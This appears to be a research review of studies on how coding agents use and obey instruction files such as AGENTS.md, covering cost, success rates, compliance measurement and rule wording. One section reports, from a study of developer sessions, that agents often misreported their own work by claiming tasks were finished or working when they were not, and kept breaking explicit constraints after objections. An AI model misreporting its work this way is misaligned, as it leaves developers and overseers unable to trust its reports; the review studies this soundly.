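A later test with GPT-5.2 removed one type of content at a time from the model-written files. Removing the testing instructions cut the average cost per task by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench, without significantly changing the success rate. File length had no clear relation to cost. These results suggest that the agents spent more because they followed the files' instructions, rather than because they had more text to read.

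More exploration did not get the agents to the relevant files sooner. Eight of the 12 instruction files written by developers contained an overview of the codebase, as did nearly all of those written by Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the developers had changed in their own solution. GPT-5.1 mini took longer when there was an instruction file because it ran commands to find and read it, sometimes several times, although the text was already in its prompt.

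Overviews may help so little partly because agents can find the same information elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the CTXBENCH repositories, including README files and example code, and ran three of the four agents again. Model-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file may therefore help in a project with no other documentation but not in a well-documented one. The researchers think this could explain why some developers report that their agents improved after they added one.

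### Smaller experiments on success

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result in July with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more. The tasks came from accepted pull requests in three Python repositories, one of which, opshin, is also in CTXBENCH. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 288 scored runs. The agent had either no guidance, the full AGENTS.md in its prompt throughout, or a set of topic pages it could open at any point. For two of the repositories, the topic pages contained 10 to 18 times as much text as AGENTS.md.

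| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
| Full AGENTS.md | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Pages to open on demand | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

These numbers barely differ, but the experiment could have missed a large effect. Most tasks were so easy or so hard for a given agent that it always passed or always failed, whatever the guidance. In Khatri's simulation, 17 tasks would reveal a true improvement of 30 points only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting one of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. Detecting a gain of 2.4 points, as on CTXBENCH, would take far more. Khatri also gives a tighter bound of 10 to 15 points, depending on the agent, but says it falls short of a properly powered test.

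Khatri's account of the failures is more informative than the totals. Khatri examined four tasks in which the agent's code failed only a few hidden tests, and concluded each time that the agent lacked skill rather than knowledge that a file could supply. In one opshin task, the agent built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug that no plausible AGENTS.md would have prevented.

A less clear case is a task in Firebase's Python library that required handling expired login tokens. The developers' solution refreshed a token before it expired, while the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then retried. In one run, the code passed 109 tests and failed one. Khatri classes this as choosing the wrong pattern, and so as a lack of skill. But if both approaches would have worked for users, the agent lacked knowledge of a preference that somebody could have written down. The project's actual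 file evidently did not help. Claude Code solved the task in two of three runs with no guidance, one of three with AGENTS.md and none of three with the topic pages. Khatri did not test a file that stated this preference, and notes that task-specific information might still help.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, did find that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved more tasks when given rules. They chose 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the agent had solved in one or two of three trial runs, so that rules could either raise or lower its success rate. The agent solved 50.0% of them with no rules and 63.8% with rules the researchers had compiled from good practice. It also solved 63.8% with rule files picked at random from GitHub, and 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of programming, such as advice on web interfaces for a Python bug. It did better with each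 of the seven sets of rules tested than with none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having instructions, almost regardless of their content, makes the model work more carefully.

Another possible explanation is that the run without rules scored low by chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated that condition three times on the same 58 tasks for their next experiment, the agent averaged 60.3%. Two of the seven sets of rules beat that average, one matched it and four fell below it. None of the seven original comparisons was statistically significant on its own. The researchers rely on all seven pointing the same way, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But all seven comparisons used the same baseline run, so one low score could have produced every result.

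### Why costs rise in one study and fall in another

Before these results appeared, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that the files make agents more efficient. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 accepted pull requests from ten repositories, each both with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median runtime fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell 16.6%. Both differences were statistically significant.

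This does not necessarily contradict the 20% increase in cost that Gloaguen and colleagues found, because Lulla and colleagues did not calculate what their runs cost. An agent reads far more than it writes. In Lulla and colleagues' median run with the file, Codex took in about 121,000 tokens and produced 2,440. The time a run takes depends heavily on how much the agent writes, but its price also depends on how much it reads, and the median number of input tokens was 3.4% higher with the file. A typical run could therefore finish sooner and cost about the same.

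The choice of measure probably doesn't explain all of the difference in results. In the study by Lulla and colleagues, the mean number of input tokens fell by about 10%, though not significantly, while agents on CTXBENCH clearly took more steps. The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues accepted only pull requests that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files, and only repositories whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suggest that these descriptions saved Codex some exploration. That is possible for small changes, but they did not examine what the agent did in each run. Gloaguen and colleagues did, and found no such saving.

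The content of the instructions also matters. Instructions to test make the agent run more tests, which is why removing them made the CTXBENCH runs cheaper. The AGENTS.md in opshin has the opposite effect because it includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri noticed this only after the main analysis, the result rests on five tasks, and Codex showed no similar change. Still, the mechanism is simple enough to be believable, and without the warning an agent can learn how long the tests take only by waiting for them.

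Two of the four agents on CTXBENCH ran GPT models in Codex, and costs rose for those as well. This rules out another explanation for the conflicting results, Khatri's suggestion that one study used Codex and the other used Claude.

Lulla and colleagues found savings, but they did not check whether the code worked. They inspected 50 of the tasks to make sure that Codex had made a real attempt, which rules out empty answers but not lower-quality ones. Some of the savings could therefore come from Codex stopping before it had finished.

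### Working code and the code a developer wants

The studies that measured success all used hidden tests, which are a fair measure of whether a file helps an agent produce working software but a poor measure of whether it helps the agent understand what its user wants. The CTXBENCH descriptions make this second problem worse because they leave out so little.

To check their method, Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of SWE-bench tasks in the fuller CTXBENCH style and ran two of the models again without instruction files. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3's from 30.3% to 46.9%. Some of the improvement may come from hints, since the model that wrote the descriptions was given the solution, although it was instructed not to reveal it. Still, the gains of about 14 and 17 points are several times larger than the average effect of any instruction file in the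 study. The CTXBENCH descriptions already included much of what a user would normally leave out.

For the to-do application's new endpoint, a CTXBENCH description would give the address, the fields in the reply and the exact error message for a missing task, so the instruction file would mostly settle things that the hidden tests don't check. The researchers had good reason to edit the opshin test so that it no longer required one exact error message, because an agent could have written working code with a different one. But if the project had an instruction file that prescribed how to word errors, following it would not have improved an agent's score.

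In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, one rule changed the identifier format every time. A benchmark that counted only passed tests would not have shown this effect, because code in either format passed.

Khatri's tasks are a partial exception. The prompts were the developers' own descriptions of their pull requests, and the tests came with the developers' code, so an unstated preference could decide whether an agent passed. This may have happened with the login tokens, but there were too few tasks to show much about how often it happens.

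The effort to conform may even lower an agent's score on tests. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent 18 rules and removed one at a time, on 35 tasks. Removing the rule to follow the repository's existing style raised the success rate by more than five points. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers read it as a sign that such rules distract a capable agent from the main task. That may be true, but they did not check whether the code matched the repository's style less closely without the rule, which a developer who wrote the rule would want to know.

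Agents sometimes fail a task because they follow the instruction file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents with late-2026 models and found that a rules file changed three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, Codex CLI, lost 31 points because the file had a rule against processing the same request twice, and the agent applied it more broadly than the hidden tests allowed.

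## How often agents obey the rules in real projects

Hidden tests rarely show whether an agent obeyed the instruction file. *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, a November 2026 study by Gianmario Voria and colleagues, measured this directly. The researchers took rules from the instruction files of real projects, turned as many as they could into small checking programs, and ran these on 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. They followed most rules either every time or never, so few rules were close to that average.

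Voria and colleagues took the instruction files from a collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had assembled, and the commits from AIDev, a dataset of agents' work on GitHub. Because instruction files change often, they treated each version as a separate snapshot and matched it to the commits that agents made while it was current, so that no agent was judged against rules added later. They kept only commits that they could attribute to GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or Codex on strong evidence, such as a bot account. They could see which version of the file was in the repository at the time of a commit, but not whether the harness had given it to the model.

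The agents in the study are probably quite old. Voria and colleagues give no dates for the commits, but *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reports that the dataset stops at 1 August 2025. If the study used that version, its agents predate its publication by at least 15 months, and newer models may well behave differently.

### From 14,902 statements to 2,053 tested rules

A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 snapshots, an average of 24 each. It then judged each one against three criteria:

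- An instruction is explicit if the file states it directly, so that nobody has to infer it from an example or the context.
- It is actionable if it describes something concrete that an agent can do while changing software.
- It is observable if someone can check it from what the agent leaves behind, such as code, documentation and settings, without knowing how the agent reasoned or which commands it ran.

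The table shows how the candidates change as these criteria and two further steps are applied. All the examples except the linter rule are invented for the to-do application.

| Step | Instructions left | Lost at this step | Example of what drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | | |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 4,578 | A code sample that uses `created_at`, with no stated rule about names |
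| Also actionable | 8,726 | 1,598 | "Simplicity matters in this project" |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 2,174 | "Run the linter before committing" |
| Has a checking script | 4,123 | 2,429 | "Never show one user's tasks to another" |
| Tested on a commit | 2,053 | 2,070 | A rule about a settings file that no agent changed |

The rule to run the linter is clear and easy to obey, but the commit doesn't show whether the agent obeyed it. Tidy code proves little, since an agent can write it without running the linter. The requirement that compliance be observable in the commit affected instructions on building and running the software most. Of the 767 that were explicit and actionable, only 189 were also observable.

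Even the count of 6,552 qualifying instructions is probably too high. When Voria checked the model's labels on a sample of 84 snapshots, the explicitness and actionability labels were right more than 95% of the time, but the observability labels only 85%. Nearly all the errors Voria corrected were instructions the model had wrongly accepted. In the corrected sample, 27.7% of instructions met all three criteria, compared with 44.0% in the full set. If the lower share held across the full set, about 4,100 instructions would have qualified.

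To turn an instruction into a check, the researchers had another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, write ten candidate scripts and ten test cases. Each test case was a pair of made-up commits, one that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers ran every script on every test case and accepted a script if it passed at least two of the ten cases and at least one other script agreed with it on 60% or more of the cases that the best script passed. They had first tried requiring exact agreement, but scripts almost never agreed exactly in a pilot.

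This standard is fairly low, yet 37% of the observable instructions didn't meet it. For 1,006 of them, no script passed any test cases. Only 48 of the 99 security rules had accepted scripts. The study doesn't explain why, but the example in the table suggests one difficulty. A web service can check who owns a task in many ways, and a short script would have to recognise all of them. Rules about architecture and testing had accepted scripts more often than average, though one might expect them to be hard to check too.

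Finally, a rule can be tested only on a commit to which it applies. The researchers decided this by file type, so a rule whose test cases contained Python files applied to every commit that touched a Python file. Rules about the commit message or branch name applied to all commits. About half of the scripts had no suitable commit to test. Configuration rules were the easiest of the larger categories to turn into scripts, but only 99 of their 269 scripts had anything to test, probably because agents seldom changed the relevant files.

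The 59.8% therefore applies to 13.8% of the original candidates, and half of those are implementation details, such as naming and code style. It provides very little evidence about whether agents run the tests or ask before installing something when a file tells them to.

### Always or never

For each of the 2,053 rules, the researchers calculated the share of applicable commits in which the agent followed it, then averaged these compliance rates. A rule tested on 50 commits therefore counts the same as a rule tested on one. Agents followed 1,116 rules (54.4%) in every applicable commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in some but not all.

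Part of this split is an artefact of small samples. Of the 2,053 rules, 540 had only one applicable commit, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%, and the median rule had three. Suppose an agent follows a rule 60% of the time, with each commit independent. The table shows how often the rule would seem to be always, never or sometimes followed.

| Commits tested | Followed in all | Followed in none | In between |
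|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| 5 | 8% | 1% | 91% |

If an agent follows a rule a little more often than not, measuring its compliance on a single commit always gives either 0% or 100%. The chance of getting one of these extremes falls to 28% with three commits and about 9% with five. If agents treated all rules like this one, the split between rules with 0% and 100% compliance would nearly vanish once the researchers set aside the rules with few commits.

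Among the 1,144 rules with at least three applicable commits, 87.3% were followed either 0% or 100% of the time. Among the 819 with at least five, the figure was 86.2%. Small numbers of commits per rule therefore cannot explain most of this split. However, a perfect record over a few commits doesn't show that an agent will always follow a rule, since an agent that follows it 90% of the time has a 59% chance of following it in five commits out of five.

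Voria and colleagues conclude that checking a few rules gives little assurance about the rest, because a reviewer may happen to pick rules the agent follows and miss the ones it always breaks. A team would do better to test each rule it cares about on a few commits.

### Differences between rules and between agents

Average compliance varied considerably by type of rule. The table lists eight of the 18 categories the researchers could test.

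| Kind of rule | Rules tested | Mean compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Agents followed implementation rules more often than testing rules. This was the only difference between two categories that remained statistically significant when the researchers restricted the comparison to rules with at least three commits, and then to rules with at least five. The effect is small. If one rule of each kind is picked at random, the implementation rule is about 15 percentage points more likely to have the higher compliance rate than the lower one.

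The low figure for development process, which covers rules on things like commit messages and branch names, is less certain. In the full sample it was significantly lower than in three other categories, but only 14 of the 50 rules had three or more applicable commits and only seven had five. With so few rules left, none of the three differences was still significant, although the average fell further, to 21.4%. The gap may be real, and Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest moving such rules into hooks or other enforced checks. Some of these rules may also be outside the model's control, since some tools name branches themselves. AIDev uses those names as one of the signs of an agent's work.

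Copilot's mean compliance rate was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code was small but held at both stricter thresholds, while its lead over Codex did not hold as the number of Codex rules fell from 117 to 56 and then to 22. The rates for Claude Code and Codex were indistinguishable at every threshold.

This doesn't show that Copilot was more obedient. The agents worked in different repositories, on different tasks and under different rules, and the researchers did not adjust for these differences. If Copilot's files contained more naming rules and fewer testing rules, its average would be higher even if all three agents were equally obedient. The study also doesn't mention merging rules that stay the same between versions of a file, so the same rule may count more than once. A project that edited its file often could then have too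 much influence on its agent's average and make the differences between agents look more certain than they are.

### What the scripts get wrong

One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly checked what the rule required, while the rest measured something else. Given the sample size, the true share of correct scripts could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

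The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. Suppose the to-do application's instruction file tells agents to name each test file after the code it tests, "as in `test_tasks.py`". A faulty script might require a file called `test_tasks.py` in every commit, and would then fail an agent that had correctly added `test_projects.py`. Such mistakes make agents look less obedient than they were, as do scripts that recognise only one of several acceptable ways to follow a rule.

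Another weakness is that most of the scripts search for a violation and report compliance if they find none, which makes agents look more obedient than they are. When the researchers ran the scripts on a commit that contained nothing relevant, 62.3% of them reported that the agent had followed the rule. Matching rules to commits by file type removes the most obvious of these cases, but others remain. For example, a rule for Python files might require every endpoint to return a message with a 404. If an agent edits a Python file that only formats dates, the script still checks the commit, finds no offending endpoint, and counts the commit as compliant.

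The 59.8% rate of disobedience that Voria and colleagues report could be too high or too low. Some of their scripts are too lenient and miss disobedience, while others are too strict and overstate it, and they acknowledge that they cannot work out the net effect. Yet they say in several places that the true rate can only be higher, which would follow if lenient scripts were the only problem.

These errors could also contribute to the split between "always" and "never", since a faulty script tends to make the same mistake each time. A script that requires `test_tasks.py` will mark commit after commit as a violation, and a script that never detects violations will pass every commit. Adding commits doesn't correct these mistakes, so the check on rules with five or more commits can't rule out this explanation.

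The scripts also checked the full contents of each changed file, not just the lines the agent changed. If an old function in `tasks.py` has a forbidden name, every commit that touches the file may count as a violation, even if all the code the agent wrote followed the rule. The rule could then score 0% over ten commits because of one line a person wrote years earlier.

Measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole split. In the identifier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which tested format far more precisely, agents often made the same choice in all 15 runs under the same conditions. They may well be similarly consistent about many rules in real projects. But the study can't show how many of the 766 rules at 0% the agents really ignored.

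### Whether the file made the difference

A compliance rate measures how often code matches a rule, which it may do even when the rule didn't influence the agent. Voria and colleagues had no commits from the same projects without the instruction, so they could not tell how often agents would have followed the rule anyway.

Agents probably follow some rules almost every time, with or without an instruction. `snake_case` is standard practice in Python, and the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested wrote `project_id` by default, so an instruction to use `snake_case` in a Python project would probably score close to 100% even if the harness never loaded the instruction file. Such a rule is explicit, actionable and observable, so it meets the criteria of Voria and colleagues. They argue that those criteria still favour rules specific to a project, which agents are less likely to follow by default.

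The existing code can have the same effect, because developers often write rules that describe what their code already does. An agent that copies that code will then obey the rule even without the file. The before-and-after test of the indentation rule by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues provides a baseline, but only for two projects. Isolating the file's effect requires a controlled experiment, such as the one in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), which varied four features of the file's structure.

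Existing code can also break the rules that developers write for it. For *ContextCov*, Reshabh Sharma (2026) generated AGENTS.md files for the 12 repositories behind SWE-bench Lite, using only rules supported by the projects' own documentation, linter settings or automated tests. A language model turned the rules into 788 checks, which flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. People reviewed 384 of these and confirmed 82.8%, which suggests about 4,500 real violations in total. An agent working in one of these repositories would find many examples of code that breaks the rules in its instruction file.

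*ContextCov* also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, which attempted all 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks in an open-source harness called OpenCode, with the AGENTS.md in its prompt. In 67.0% of the tasks, the finished changes broke none of the rules that the checks could test. This figure measures something different from the 59.8% that Voria and colleagues found, because a single violation failed an entire set of changes, and each repository had about 66 checks. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62 violations per task, so it broke very few of the rules it was given, although many of them would have been irrelevant to the task.

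When the agent received reports of violations from the checks and could try again up to five times, the share without violations rose to 88.3%. Some of that gain is expected because the same checks produced both the feedback and the score. But feedback alone was not enough to improve compliance. When another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the instruction file and criticised the changes instead, the share fell to 50.3%. The checks identified exactly which rule the agent had broken and where, whereas the agent often went through repeated rounds without satisfying the critic.

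### Broken rules that leave no trace in a commit

Conversations between developers and agents can reveal some behaviour that commits don't show. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

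In 38.3% of the complaints, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, making this the most common type. Many of the constraints concerned how the agent worked rather than the code it produced. Developers had told agents not to ask for confirmation, to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark a task as done only after approval, and some agents kept breaking these rules even after repeated objections. The researchers attributed about 74% of the violations to the agent simply failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They found that the agent had put its own default, such as a standard good practice, ahead of the developer's request in only 5%.

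The 38.3% is a share of complaints, not of rules, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a compliance rate. Nobody counted the instructions that agents followed without comment. Many of the constraints were also direct requests in the chat rather than rules in a file. The data also leave out problems that developers didn't notice or quietly fixed themselves, such as a badly named variable.

An agent's reports to the user can make violations harder to notice. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming that something was finished or working when it wasn't. More than a quarter of these episodes also involved a broken constraint, where the agent said it had met a condition set by the developer but the conversation showed that it hadn't. Among the 1,504 episodes whose resolution the researchers could see, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3.0%, and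 the developer had to object in 91.5%.

Constraint violations made up 49.5% of episodes in command-line tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, compared with 32.3% in agents built into code editors. Tang and colleagues caution that people use the two kinds of tool for different work. Developers tend to hand over larger tasks on the command line, which gives an agent more time to lose track of a constraint and the developer fewer chances to step in.

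Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less and less often per message, but violated constraints made up a growing share of their objections, while the shares for wrong diagnoses and faulty code declined. This suggests that agents improved faster at writing working code than at following instructions. Agents didn't necessarily break rules more often in 2026 than in 2025, because the overall rate of objections fell. Tang and colleagues say the difference in improvement may be because model developers can easily reward code that passes its tests during training, while obedience to a particular user's constraints is much harder to score.

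## What makes a written rule more or less likely to be followed

Voria and colleagues could not tell from commits why agents followed some rules and ignored others. Two controlled experiments from 2026 got closer to an answer by adding one arbitrary rule to instruction files and varying one factor at a time. The rule requires the agent to put the comment "@tracked" at the start of every function it writes or changes.

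*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, a May 2026 study by Damon McMillan, varied the structure of the instruction files in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of the rule instead.

### A marker that never appears by chance

Agents would probably use `snake_case` names in Python without a rule, but they have no reason to add an "@tracked" comment unless told to. McMillan checked this by running Claude Code without an instruction file, and none of the 1,669 functions it wrote or changed had the comment. Any "@tracked" comment in the other sessions was therefore a response to the rule. A short program can also detect the comment reliably, which avoids the faulty scripts that made the commit study hard to interpret.

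Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, measured how much an agent's defaults can inflate its compliance rate. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with several rounds of requests and scored 256 rules. They ran tasks with a rule withheld to see whether it went against the agents' defaults, and labelled the remaining rules by judgement. Every model complied less often with rules that opposed its defaults than with rules overall, by 5.8 percentage points on average. Those rules made up about half of the scored cases, so the gap between them and the other half must have been roughly 12 points.

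These figures are uncertain because a language model helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and a different model gave the same verdict on only 62% of a small sample. In the cases that programs scored alone, the average gap was 13.1 points instead of 5.8, though those cases covered a different mix of rules.

The marker is a good measure partly because it is simple, but its simplicity also limits what it can show. An agent that reads the rule can hardly misunderstand it, and never has to decide whether it applies to a particular function. A rule against showing one user's tasks to another requires the agent to notice that an endpoint might do so and work out how to prevent it. An agent could mark every function and still break this rule. McMillan therefore warns that the compliance rates do not carry over to more demanding rules.

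### The structure of the instruction files

Most of McMillan's sessions used Sonnet 4.6 on a small template for web applications. The agent received one of five assignments, such as adding an endpoint or building an analytics page, and worked on it without further input. McMillan tested each arrangement of the instruction files 50 times, ten per assignment, and calculated the share of new or changed functions that had the marker.

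| What varied | Versions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two more CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

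None of the four features had a statistically significant effect, though the experiment could have missed a real one. For length and the contradicting rule, McMillan therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 19 times as probable if the contradicting rule had no effect as if it had one, and about ten times as probable if length had no effect. The ratios depend on how large an effect the analyst expects, but under every assumption McMillan tried, the data favoured "no effect" by at least 4.5 to 1. The length calculation tests for a steady rise or fall, so it is weaker evidence against a peak at medium lengths.

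Position and the number of files have no such support. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects of more than about six points for these two features seems too strong. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than near the top, and 6.0 points lower with the extra files in subfolders. The margin of error is about six points either way, so each result is compatible with anything from no difference to a drop of about 12 points. Both comparisons also use the same 50 sessions as the baseline, so an unusually good result in those sessions would make both alternatives look worse.

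Moving a rule from the top to the bottom of a 250-line instruction file changes little, because the file takes up only two or three thousand tokens in a prompt that may grow to many times that length. A rule's position in the prompt as a whole may matter. Anthropic says its earlier models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end of their context than at the start, and other researchers have found that models use information in the middle of long texts less well.

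The result for length is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's advice to keep each file under 200 lines. Anthropic gives no figures for how much compliance falls as files get longer, and the shortest file in McMillan's experiment had the lowest compliance rate. However, McMillan scored only the marker, so the experiment can't show whether agents with longer files neglected other rules. The results also don't cover files of several thousand lines.

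The number of rules may matter more than the number of lines. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 simple rules for writing a single text, such as words to include and the number of paragraphs. With 80 rules or more, no model produced a text that satisfied all of them. The models could still have followed most of the rules, since a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would satisfy them all in fewer than 2% of its texts, if its mistakes were independent. The experiment is only indirect evidence about instruction files because the models were not working as coding agents.

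The finding on contradictions may depend on how the ban was worded. AGENTS.md banned all comments inside functions except documentation, which clearly rules out the marker. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions, yet the agents used the marker as often with the ban as without it. One possible reason is that the marker rule was more specific and came with a purpose, an internal code audit, so the agents could treat it as an exception to a general style rule. A ban that named "@tracked" might have had more effect, but McMillan did not test one.

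### Compliance within a session

The assigned task affected compliance more than anything about the files did. Sonnet 4.6 marked 71.3% of functions when it built the analytics page but only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. It wrote or changed a similar number of functions in each task, about 15 per session for the page and 17.5 for the sidebar.

The sidebar was the only assignment that mainly involved changing existing code. Agents tend to copy the code around them, so the many existing functions without the marker may have led the agent to leave it out. McMillan lists existing patterns as a possible cause, but the two assignments differed in too many ways to single one out.

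Changing the codebase or the model also had a larger effect than rearranging the files. With the same instruction file, compliance was 67.7% in the template and 56.7% in Umami, a bigger application. Opus 4.6, a more capable model than Sonnet 4.6, marked only 54.9% of functions in the template. Opus 4.7 marked 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, and in some sessions it asked a question instead of writing code.

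McMillan also found that the odds of a function having the marker fell by 5.6% on average with each further function the agent wrote in a session. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a compliance rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Ten further functions would multiply those odds by 0.944¹⁰, bringing them to about 5.06 to 1, which is a compliance rate of 83.5%. If compliance started at 60%, the same fall in odds would lower compliance by more percentage points, to about 46%.

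These illustrate an average, and no assignment followed such a smooth curve. The decline was steepest for the analytics page, where the odds fell by about 17% per function. A third assignment, adding a login system, showed no overall decline. The next table covers functions in component files, which contain reusable parts of a web page, and groups them by when the agent wrote them.

| Assignment | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
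|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics page | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

Compliance stayed high throughout the session in files that define whole pages and their layout. Agents often wrote these files late in the session, so overall compliance seemed to recover towards the end.

McMillan noticed this decline only while examining the data, so it needs a separate test. It is too large to be explained by sampling error, and it appeared in the same direction in Umami and with Opus 4.6. Its cause is much less clear. The rule may lose influence as code and tool output accumulate after it in the prompt. But the kinds of function that agents write also change over a session, and agents may be less likely to comment a one-line helper at any point in the session. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the kind of function and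 its place in the session independently.

Some of the data also don't fit a gradual loss of influence. In sessions where the agent left out at least one marker, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still marked 55% of later functions. *ContextEcho* (2026) found something similar in 57 long coding sessions, though it measured changes in the assistant's manner rather than obedience to rules. Those changes could appear by the first measurement and did not build up steadily.

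A failure to load the file also cannot explain all the omissions. In 112 sessions the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, so it had certainly read it, yet it still left the marker out of 28% of its functions, compared with 37% in sessions where it did not mention the rule.

If agents do follow rules less as a session goes on, repeating the rules at the right moment might help. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a harness that does this with short reminders. For example, if the agent is about to declare a job finished while its to-do list has an open item, the harness adds a message that names the item. In early experiments, agents complied more often with reminders in the "user" role than in the "system" role, even though system messages officially rank higher. McMillan also recommends hooks that repeat a rule during the session, but did not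 test them.

### Four wordings of one rule

McMillan used the same wording throughout. Tsuchida and colleagues tested four wordings on 86 CTXBENCH tasks from ten repositories, using newer models. They added the rule as the last line of each project's own instruction file, so its position and the text around it stayed the same. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, ran in the Qwen Code harness. Each agent attempted each task three times with each wording.

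The wordings in the table are slightly shortened. Each percentage is the share of sessions in which every Python function the agent added or changed had the marker, averaged over tasks.

| Style | Wording | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Add the marker to every Python function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| With a reason | The same, "because our code-audit system uses this marker to identify agent-touched functions" | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
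| Conditional | If you add or modify a Python function, add the marker | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition | Never add or modify a Python function without the marker | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four sentences require the same thing, yet Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 17.3% to 71.6%. Opus 5's compliance varied less, by 14 points. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never marked every function, so its results can't show whether wording matters. Because the open-weight models ran only in Qwen Code, it is unclear whether their low scores come from the models or from the way the harness presents the file.

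All three agents whose compliance depended on wording followed the rule significantly less often when it was worded as a conditional than when it was stated directly or with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily overlook a rule if it first has to judge whether a condition applies. They may be right, but they tried only one sentence in each style, so the cause could be something else about the conditional sentence.

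In *Harness-IF*, Huang and colleagues found that agents followed 79.7% of conditional rules, compared with 76.0% of direct requirements and prohibitions. But these were different rules, and the conditional ones may have been easier to follow. Tsuchida and colleagues' study is the better test of wording because it kept the rule the same. A developer loses nothing by leaving out the "if" when a rule applies to all new code anyway.

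It is less clear whether a rule should come with a reason. Including one made no detectable difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and raised gpt-oss-120b's by 14. A team that shares one file across different agents therefore can't assume that wording that works well for one agent will work for the others.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a survey in which 78% of developers said they had changed their rules to correct an agent's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition. Sonnet 5's poor result with "never modify a function without the marker" may not apply to most prohibitions, because that rule is unusual. It uses a double negative to tell the agent to add something, whereas a rule such as "never edit generated files" only requires the agent to leave something alone.

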